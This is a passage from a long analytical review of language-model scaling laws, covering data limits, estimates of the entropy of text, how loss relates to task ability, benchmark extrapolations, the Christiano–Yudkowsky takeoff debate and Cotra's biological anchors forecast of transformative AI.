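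He judged from OpenAI's chart that the full GPT-3 had roughly reached this stage, and concluded that developers would soon have to use extra compute mainly to train on more text. He did not think this refuted the scaling hypothesis, because scale would still help, but he doubted that there was enough text. By his count, GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 238 billion of them different, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held 410 billion. He treated that archive as practically all available text. If so, scaling up on text alone would not remain productive much beyond GPT-3, and a noticeably smarter successor would have to be trained on images or other data as well.

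Others replied that developers could choose their text better. Gwern suggested running a small model over Common Crawl and discarding the passages it could already predict. This would help only if there was more text than developers could train a model on, and nostalgebraist feared there soon wouldn't be. He also thought specialized collections, such as the code on GitHub, would improve a model mostly in their own fields. A commenter disagreed, arguing that GitHub's contents reflect much of the world because people use it for everything from bug reports to political organizing.

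Another commenter wondered whether the data law depended on the choice of training text rather than on language itself. Most web text repeats familiar patterns, and a model that has learned them gains little from more examples, while rare ideas may appear too few times for the model to learn them. With better-selected text, the loss might fall faster than OpenAI's law predicted.

Nostalgebraist was right that the balance would shift towards text, but he underestimated how much text was available. The 410 billion tokens were what remained of Common Crawl after OpenAI filtered it. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025, though in many languages.

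### Was the data law itself wrong?

After DeepMind published its revised allocation rule, a LessWrong commenter also questioned OpenAI's data law. DeepMind had argued that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule made short training runs look worse than they were. If so, the commenter reasoned, the same fault should have affected the runs used to fit the data law, because OpenAI stopped each one when the test loss stopped falling, which happens early when there is little text. The measured losses for small datasets would then be too high and the fitted line too steep, so more text would lower the loss more slowly than OpenAI thought.

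In later experiments, the schedule had little effect on the allocation rule, but the long warm-up could have caused the same distortion in the data experiment. On the smallest subset, with about 22 million tokens, the warm-up would have lasted some 70 passes through the text. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a suitable warm-up, so the size of any error is unknown.

A shallower data law would bring the crossing closer, but making better use of scarce text would move it further away. Kaplan and colleagues had made little effort to do this. They used one fixed amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorizing, and did not tune it. The methods of Kim and colleagues cut the loss attainable from 200 million tokens by an estimated 15%. If better methods lowered the loss by that much for every amount of text, the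 crossing would move about a thousandfold further away. The data law describes what models trained with one method could learn from a given amount of text, so it cannot set a limit for every method.

### DeepMind's floor

DeepMind's 2022 formula has a floor of 1.69 nats per token, strikingly close to OpenAI's conjectured 1.7.

This agreement is probably a coincidence. DeepMind used a different collection of text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of about 50,000, and changing either changes the loss per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* also corrected DeepMind's estimate of the floor to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the difference arose because their fitting program had averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made the program stop before it had found the best values.

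GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is below the corrected floor of 1.82. But a floor in nats per token means little outside the dataset and vocabulary it was measured on, so this isn't evidence that GPT-3 went below the entropy of language.

Two months after DeepMind's announcement, a short note on LessWrong pointed out that most readers had noticed the new advice on model size but overlooked the constant in DeepMind's law, which gave the curve a different shape. The note plotted both laws against compute. At 10^21 operations, they predict almost the same loss, 2.35 nats by OpenAI's law and 2.34 by DeepMind's. At 3 × 10^26, about a thousand times GPT-3's compute, OpenAI's law gives 1.25 and DeepMind's gives 1.78. The comparison ignores differences in the text and vocabulary used for each law, but it shows that two formulas can agree in the range where there are measurements and differ widely beyond it.

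If the true curve bends towards a floor, the bend would have been almost invisible in OpenAI's January data, which could explain why OpenAI saw a straight line. Pearce and Song simulated OpenAI's experiment with DeepMind's floor built in, and a power law without any constant still fitted the results well over OpenAI's range of model sizes. Its exponent was 0.066 or 0.069, depending on which version of DeepMind's constants they used, compared with 0.057 from OpenAI's raw measurements. Pearce and Song suggest that the good fit may be why OpenAI chose the simpler formula.

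Leaving out the floor also changes the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from the public Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. The two exponents differed by a factor of nearly two, and the error of the fit was almost ten times as large without the floor. According to the paper, the same problem probably affects OpenAI's October 2020 fit for language, which has an exponent of 0.07 for model size and no floor. The paper also warns against subtracting a guessed floor and drawing a straight line through the rest, because the loss left for the largest models is so small that a slight error in the floor distorts the slope.

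### Newer estimates of the entropy of text

Researchers can now repeat Shannon's experiment with far better models. A model's average loss on a text is an upper limit on the text's entropy. The table converts recent figures to bits per character.

| Estimate | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Printed English, letters and spaces only | 0.6–1.3 |
| OpenAI's conjecture, 2020 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.57 |
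| Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Short stories from Reddit | 0.9–1.2 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, 2026 | Books, letters and spaces only | 0.77 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026 | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.38–0.48 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026 | Web pages from 2019 | 0.63 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026 | Educational web pages | 0.59–0.64 |

Some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 925 stories with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token, which agrees with the usual reading of Shannon's result as about one bit per character. Children's stories were easier to predict and poems harder. They also tried to explain the figure by how a text divides into smaller and smaller parts, down to single tokens. If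 each passage splits at random into at most four pieces, the uncertainty about how the whole text divides comes to about 2.5 nats per token. They chose the number four to fit the sizes of the pieces, not the loss, which makes the match intriguing. But uncertainty about where a text divides differs from uncertainty about its words, so the two figures need not measure the same thing.

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds strings of letters that recur in long books from Project Gutenberg and counts which letter comes next, without using a language model. This gave 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5.

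*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It used web pages from August 2026, which older models could hardly have seen in training, and assumed a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, within a range of 0.260 to 0.334. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a large Chinese model, already reaches a loss of 0.334. In English, where a byte is nearly always one character, that equals 0.48 bits per character, well below OpenAI's 0.57. At 4.3 characters per token, it would be about 1.44 nats per token.

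This is strong evidence against a general limit of 1.7 nats, but not a direct test, because nobody has reported the same model's loss on WebText2. The floor assumed in the same paper for web pages from 2019 is higher than OpenAI's figure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues caution that a lower loss on one collection does not by itself mean a better estimate of entropy.

They also describe a way to show that models are above the floor without knowing where it is. Two networks that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training text still give different probabilities for the next token, so they can't both be right. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities lowers the loss, and the individual networks must be at least that far above the floor. Across several public model families, this disagreement shrank by only 24% to 37% for every tenfold increase in parameters.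 Networks can also share mistakes, which this method can't detect, so the true distance is larger.

There may be no single floor, because the loss may keep falling as the context gets longer. Shannon thought that the entropy per letter levelled off after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models on web text and found that the loss per character kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the decline comes from the text rather than from any one model. To check this without a model, the researchers counted pairs of characters and found weak statistical links between characters thousands of places apart.

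Data on web text are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, very slowly, as the context grows, though in poems it did seem to level off. Any floor for web text therefore depends on how much preceding text a model can use. Even a perfect measurement of the floor in OpenAI's experiment would have applied only to a window of 1,024 tokens.

### Which prediction failed?

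OpenAI was right that its laws could not all hold, but it wrongly suspected that the point where they crossed revealed something about language. The laws conflicted mainly because the allocation rule gave large models too little text.

Correcting the amount of text in the January calculation to DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter moves the point where the two laws for loss cross from 10^4 petaflop-days to beyond 10^36, even though the laws themselves are unchanged. At one petaflop-day, a model would be trained on 17 billion tokens, close to the 20 billion under OpenAI's rule. Beyond that, the amount of text would grow as C^0.5 instead of C^0.27. The limit on loss set by the data law would then fall as C^-0.0475, almost as fast as the compute law's C^-0.050. The new crossing is too far out to extrapolate either law to it with any confidence.

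The conjecture that Transformers would reach their best performance around the crossing has failed too. Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model that Scheibner and colleagues tested, took about 20,000 petaflop-days to train, twice the predicted amount, and is small by current standards. By the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, a model trained with 10^4 petaflop-days and a good balance of size and text would still be about 0.15 nats above the floor. A thousand times more compute would remove about 0.10 nats of that. The reductions in loss are getting smaller, but Henighan and colleagues had already found in their image experiments that a model can keep getting better at classification when its loss is close to the floor.

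OpenAI's straight line for compute also failed as a long-range forecast, for a different reason. It had no constant for the floor, the loss that remains however much compute is used, so it would predict losses that were too low once the floor made up most of the remaining loss. This hardly mattered up to GPT-3. It mattered most to anyone who extended the line by another three to six orders of magnitude, as Gwern did to estimate how much compute a model would need to match human prediction.

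The October hypothesis is harder to judge. It correctly implied that larger models would need more text than the January rule specified. But DeepMind found the same balance between size and text at small and large scales, which doesn't fit the idea that models switch from one rule to another near GPT-3's size. The simpler explanation is that the January rule was wrong from the start.

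## What does a lower loss say about what a model can do?

OpenAI's scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but not which tasks it will be able to do. At the end of the January 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability." They compared this with economic growth. An economy's total output can rise steadily for decades, but the growth rate doesn't show which inventions contributed to it.

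Some readers argued that a low enough loss would require general intelligence. Others thought the loss could fall a long way without models getting much smarter, and a few tried to measure how loss relates to what a model can do.

### The argument from loss to understanding

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes what a model has to learn as its loss falls. He illustrates this with rough figures for the loss, in bits per character.

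| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every byte is equally likely |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| about 2 | Word order that makes short sentences meaningful |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, genres, a few sentences that sound human |

Each stage lowers the loss by less than the one before, but requires something closer to understanding. One of his examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on that choice. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, this is only 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice a wrong "he". Letting somebody in a story die and be alive again ten sentences later adds far less than that to the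 model's loss.

Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest." He compares them to decisions in a person's life. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down stairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare situations, where one bad choice can lead to prison. The idea is older than GPT-3, and Gwern quotes Collobert and colleagues, who asked in 2011 whether a model could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the 0.2 bits per character that separated human predictions from those based on simple word statistics.

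Nostalgebraist's "larger language models may disappoint you" sets out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps. He attributes roughly the same argument to Gwern and to Leo Gao, known online as "bmk".

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on advanced geometry, or a debate among the world's leading economists, it would have to be able to write one.
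4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for an affordable increase in scale to matter.

Gwern had not found the theory convincing by itself. It felt to him like a magic trick, because many methods can solve every problem in principle but would need impossibly large computers. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that none of this had happened. His case therefore depends on the fourth premise, a claim about how fast models improve in practice.

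### How well do people predict text?

Gwern suggested human-level text prediction as a milestone, reasoning that a model that predicts text as well as a person would have to understand as much as a person. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and thought that models still had to improve by more than 0.4 bits to reach it.

These figures are inconsistent. At 4.3 characters per token, the human level of 0.7 bits per character converts to 2.09 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was 1.73, so by this measure it had already passed the human level in 2020, though it clearly could not replace people in every kind of writing. Elsewhere in the same essay, Gwern supposed that people would score about 0.86 nats per token, less than half the converted figure.

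In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models. In one experiment, people guessed the next token of web text and were correct about 30% of the time, while GPT-3 was correct about half the time. In another, people gave odds on which of two tokens was the real one, and the researchers used these odds to estimate human perplexity. People did worse on both measures than even Ada, one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

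The participants had little practice, and tokens are an unnatural unit for a human reader, so a trained person might do better. But nobody would say that Ada understood the text better than the participants did. A model can lower its loss by learning thousands of names, set phrases and web-page formats that people have little reason to memorize. Human-level loss is therefore a poor sign of human-level intelligence, and Gwern's calculation that a model would reach it around 2027 or 2038 can't be used to predict when a model would match people at anything else. The third premise still holds, because it concerns a model that has learned every pattern, and such a model would predict text far better than any person.

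### Nostalgebraist's objection

Nostalgebraist agreed with the first three premises, although he saw little evidence either way on whether the loss would stop falling before it reached the entropy of text. He rejected the fourth, arguing that the abilities people associate with general intelligence might take 100 more orders of magnitude of scale, or correspond to a drop in loss too small to measure. He had planned to connect this with a speculation by Sharma and Kaplan, who explained scaling by the dimension of the data. The data might be broad in a few directions and very thin in many others. A model would learn the broad directions first, and progress would then slow, perhaps just before the model gained the abilities that matter most.

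The usual evidence for the fourth premise was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. Nostalgebraist had several reasons to doubt that anyone had measured this properly:

- A prompt tests whether the model can guess what the user wants as well as whether it can do the task. Larger models improve at both, so their scores exaggerate the gain in ability. Another heavy user of GPT-3, who writes as janus, found that many failed translations were not attempts at translation at all. The model produced a blank line or more French. Examples in the prompt helped largely by making the request clear.
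- BERT-Large, a model about 500 times smaller, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests after fine-tuning. Either the prompts hid most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added very little.
- Gwern had counted how many poems he had to read to find a good one. It took 50 to 100 with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. Nostalgebraist answered that such a ratio does not show why the others fail. A student who knows half the material and one who knows all of it but makes random slips can get the same mark.

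He also checked a claim from OpenAI's October 2020 paper that models with 100 million parameters name George Washington as every president, while models with 3 billion get the order right. He gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at the probability of each name. When a small model's most probable name was wrong, the right one was often still in its top ten. The knowledge had grown gradually, but anyone who looked only at the most probable name would have seen a jump.

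Nostalgebraist thought the loss function encourages gradual learning. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right token from 0.1% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.30 nats, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. In his view, training therefore rewards a model most for fixing its worst weaknesses, so it becomes passable at nearly everything while it is still small. He expected larger models to be very useful but "banal". They would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and their abstract reasoning would stay relatively weak and produce little.

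janus replied that gradual improvement on single tokens can produce sudden success on longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. The middle column below adds the loss on each token, on the assumption that the model's probability for an acceptable token equals its success rate.

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all 100 are acceptable |
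|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

The loss falls by only 0.009 nats between the last two rows, but the chance of success rises from 37% to 90%. This shows concretely how Gwern's claim about the last bits could hold. The argument was new to Nostalgebraist, who pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many tokens in a row yet improves smoothly, partly because an odd word does not ruin a text. He thought janus's explanation might account for arithmetic, the one sudden jump he knew of. Before publishing the post, he added a note acknowledging two more from preliminary results of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, where models improved abruptly at around 100 billion parameters.

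Nostalgebraist described his own thinking as a "babbler" that proposes arguments and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and GPT-3 as having only the babbler. Once GPT-3 had written a bad step, that step became part of the text it had to continue. He suspected that reasoning would be easier to get from a larger system that included a language model than from the model alone.

Nostalgebraist's forecast about reasoning was wrong. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades and completing software projects that take a skilled person a day or more. But this success doesn't establish the fourth premise either, because these systems are not simply GPT-3 with a lower loss. Developers train them further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, and let them use more compute when answering. A model can then write out long working, detect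 an error and start again. Nostalgebraist still had a good idea of what GPT-3 was missing.

### Extrapolating the benchmarks

Lukas Finnveden made the most careful early attempt to turn the scaling laws into predictions about tasks. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), he used the scores that OpenAI had published for all eight GPT-3 models. He sorted the benchmarks into OpenAI's 11 categories, which included translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic, and then worked in four steps:

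1. He rescaled each score so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best possible result as 1. Where OpenAI gave a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it.
2. He plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss. Model size would have been misleading, because the small models had trained on far more text than was efficient.
3. He extended the trends in two ways, with straight lines and with S-shaped curves that level off near the maximum. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be, if anything, slightly pessimistic.
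4. He used OpenAI's joint formula for size and data to calculate the parameters, text and compute needed for each loss. Beyond about a trillion parameters, he assumed that a model would read its text only once.

Most categories improved at surprisingly similar rates. One exception was a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. The others were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where scores had jumped suddenly. Finnveden thought these two were narrow tasks that become easy once a model finds the trick. Gwern blamed the tokens, which split numbers and words in ways that hide their digits and letters, and predicted that much smaller models would succeed if they could read one character at a time.

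Finnveden forecast the compute needed for near-ceiling scores across the benchmarks, in multiples of GPT-3's compute. The costs below use his price of one dollar per 2.4 × 10^17 operations.

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Would it bring near-ceiling scores? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $130 million | He would be somewhat surprised |
| 1,000 times | $1.3 billion | About the least it would take |
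| 10,000 times | $13 billion | Possibly |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $130 billion to $1.3 trillion | More likely than not |

He expected better methods to outweigh any shortage of text and lower the last figure to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He expected cheaper hardware to lower it further, to between $1 billion and $10 billion, within five to ten years. He thought a model with such scores could easily learn to handle customer service, book appointments, find citations, summarize papers and write routine code, but would probably not automate most of the economy.

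A language researcher objected in the comments that human scores on these benchmarks are a low bar. People disagree about the answers to ambiguous questions, so a model can match the average person without being reliable enough to replace anyone. A fine-tuned T5 had already nearly matched the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and this had not transformed the economy. Finnveden replied that the makers of many benchmarks had kept only the difficult questions, so 90% on a benchmark might correspond to 99% in ordinary use.

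He checked the forecast in April 2022, after Google released PaLM, a model with about eight times GPT-3's training compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, he found that PaLM's average performance was almost exactly on trend. It was above trend on SuperGLUE and on questions designed to fool models, and below trend on factual questions and on completing passages. He had to estimate PaLM's loss from its size and training text because Google had not published it. He also thought two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the line, so the result might be slightly below trend once those improvements were counted. GPT-4, which he added in 2023, was also on trend, but OpenAI had reported only four of the benchmarks.

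The forecast therefore did well for as long as anyone could check it, and current systems do the office tasks on his list. Its main limitation was its reliance on benchmarks. Finnveden had warned that even perfect scores would be weak evidence of skill at long-term planning or original science, and guessed that a model with such scores would still be far worse than people at many important things. But he added that some simple variation on that model might be very capable. Reinforcement learning was such a variation, and nobody could have predicted how much it would add by fitting a curve to GPT-3's scores.

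### Do smooth curves mean smooth progress?

Finnveden took the steady trends as a reason to expect fewer surprises from scaling alone. In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, argued over the same inference. Christiano, who had seen a draft of the January paper, expected AI to change the world gradually, with each powerful system preceded by one that was slightly worse. Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected sudden leaps. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the change would resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

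Nobody disputed that the loss fell smoothly. One participant plotted years of results on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and concluded that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern, exasperated, answered with an imaginary interview in which a forecaster can extend the line as far as anyone likes but can't say at what loss a model could hack computers, which ability will appear next or how much money it will make. He suspected that the curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which stays flat for a while and then rises steeply. The sum would look smooth because the rises come at different times.

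Yudkowsky thought this captured his view that smooth trends might underlie every important event until the end of the world and still be useless for predicting those events. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict revenue, the jobs that AI would do and benchmark scores, and that opponents who thought these were the wrong measures should propose others. Another commenter defended the trends by comparing them to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used Moore's law to predict the iPhone, the commenter argued, but it was a good reason to expect more inventions on that scale.

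This last argument seems right about GPT-3. The loss curve gave readers in 2020 good reason to expect further surprises, but they could not use it to predict what those surprises would be.

The two sides found it hard to agree on what would count as evidence. In a published conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. He said that, if true, this flatly contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI. A couple of weeks earlier, he had counted another result as a very small point in Christiano's favour.

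Christiano and Yudkowsky did settle on one test, which Christiano described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. They staked one "bit" of credibility, which is the amount of evidence an event provides in favour of a forecaster who gave it twice the probability that the other did.

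The event happened in July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account of the conditions: two exams of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but one bit is weak evidence for a whole theory of progress. Another AI had already reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, so the gold medal followed earlier progress. The result is also of little use for judging the link between loss and ability, because OpenAI used a reasoning model, built to work through a problem at length before it answers.

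### Can developers predict task scores?

Finnveden's method assumes that two models with the same loss are about equally good at other tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports this when the training text stays the same, finding that models with equal loss had similar abilities regardless of size, amount of training or even architecture. However, the curve relating loss to ability differed greatly between tasks, and on some a lower loss did not always bring a higher score.

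The condition about training text matters because a model trained on more computer code will be better at programming than another with the same average loss. Even that condition may not always be enough, since Tay and colleagues found that deeper T5 networks could have a higher loss than larger ones and still do better after fine-tuning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with almost identical losses differed substantially on other tasks.

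Some researchers now leave out the loss and predict scores directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), from Apple, reports that the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a power law in training compute, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. Improvement that follows this formula is smooth but can look like a jump. Suppose a model gets 1% of the answers right. Each time the left-hand side halves, which always takes the same multiple of compute, the accuracy rises to its square root. It goes from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. Somebody who tested only the first and fourth of these models would see accuracy jump from 1% to 56%, although all the models follow the same formula.

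Performance also depends on how much relevant text the prompt contains. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) combines this with training compute in one formula, which predicted the scores of two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to the paper, the formula holds across three orders of magnitude in training compute and four in context length.

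No formula of this kind works for every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse. Averaging the loss over all tokens also discards useful information, because the tokens that matter for a task may be a tiny fraction of the text. The paper therefore uses a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves.

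An error of two points is small enough for many training decisions, but forecasters want to predict performance on tasks that today's models still fail, and those forecasts have been less accurate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* also cites Lourie and colleagues, who found in 2025 that only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably. Epoch AI's *how predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts on past results and found that compute predicted average scores across many tasks moderately well. Forecasts for individual tasks were less accurate but still beat chance. This is roughly what one would expect if Gwern was right that many separate jumps add up to a smooth total.

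### Are the returns to scale poor?

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that the scaling laws, which people usually cite as proof that scaling works, show extremely poor returns. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The paradox is that models had still improved remarkably quickly, partly because developers had increased their spending just as dramatically.

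Ord's arithmetic is correct, and it is a useful warning to anyone who mistakes a straight line on logarithmic axes for rapid progress. But halving the total loss is an odd target if much of it is the entropy of text, which no model can remove. Halving only the rest takes about 50 times as much compute, according to the corrected version of DeepMind's formula. That is still a large increase, but far smaller than the million-fold increase Ord calculated for halving the total loss.

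Neither number measures the return that a customer or a government would care about. In janus's example, a reduction of 0.009 nats per token turned a task that usually fails into one that usually works. On a task that models have already mastered, the same reduction might make no useful difference. Whether scaling is worthwhile depends on which tasks the next reduction in loss would make possible, which the scaling laws for loss don't predict.

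## How did the biological anchors forecast use the results?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a model about as powerful as a human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whom Kaplan and colleagues had thanked in their January 2020 paper, used scaling laws for one step of the calculation, estimating how much training data such a model would need. Cotra compared models with the brain because OpenAI's laws did not show how low a model's loss must fall before it can do a scientist's job.

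TAI stands for transformative AI, by which Cotra meant a single model whose copies, once put to work, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She dated the draft July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. It grew out of discussions with two technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei co-wrote the January paper, but Cotra warned readers not to attribute her conclusions to either adviser.

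Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* that he found the biological anchors forecast more informative than any other forecast of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

### The six anchors

There is no agreed way to calculate how much computation went into making a human brain, so Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

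| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 30,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 30 million | 20% |
| Genome | A brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10 billion | 10% |
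| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 300 trillion | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 3 × 10^17 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

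Cotra calculated the lifetime and evolution anchors directly. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs 10^24 in a billion seconds. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. She then ruled out amounts so small that some company would already have succeeded with them, which raised the median to 10^28. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by the 10^25 operations per second she attributed to all the animals alive at a typical moment, most of them as simple as worms.

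### From a brain to a date

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. All three use the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second, P is its number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training samples, and H is the length of each sample in seconds. With Cotra's central values, the calculation goes like this:

1. The model performs 10^16 operations per second, ten times as many as a brain, because Cotra judged the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than nature's. These are "subjective" seconds, the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
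2. Existing networks, run at human speed, would perform between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second. Cotra used about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. This is close to the number of synapses in a brain, and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.
3. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or roughly two per parameter.
4. If each sample lasts 32 seconds, the midpoint of the short-horizon range, training takes 2 × 10^16 subjective seconds.
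5. Multiplied by the 10^16 operations in each second, this comes to 2 × 10^32 operations.

Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions instead of central values, and her medians were lower than the products of the central values by a factor of two to twenty.

Step 4 depends on what she called the effective horizon length. She defined it, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Checking the next token may be enough to judge a change to a text predictor, but it may take years to judge a change that affects how well a model runs a company.

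Cotra suspected that a transformative model would need a long horizon because it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Ordinary training was far less efficient. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the game StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while a human professional needs a few. Evolution selected animals for quick learning over generations that lasted months or years, so developers might need similarly long trials to find a model that learns well.

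She also listed ways around this. People could reward good-looking steps without waiting for the final result, or a model could build long plans from short steps of reasoning. OpenAI's Dota 2 system had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it had beaten human players at a game that typically lasted around twenty. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, but more than four years if it is 20%.

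Cotra turned estimates of the computation needed into dates by projecting three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. The forecast gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

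### Where the scaling laws enter

The scaling law is the term K × P^α, which converts the size of a model into a number of training samples. Cotra reviewed theory and experiments to estimate K and α, gave each a probability distribution, and described the relation as "close to linear". Neither of OpenAI's rules for data has an exponent of 0.8, so she cannot have taken that value from the January paper alone.

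The genome anchor uses the same term, but the exponent matters little for it because the estimate requires hardly any extrapolation in size. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and developers had already trained networks with that many parameters. The exponent matters most for the three neural network anchors.

It also affects how plausible the lifetime anchor looks. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% weight, partly because it would require a brain-sized model to learn from far less data than the trend in existing models implied, even with a horizon under one second. Someone who expected data needs to grow slowly would have had less reason to give it so little weight.

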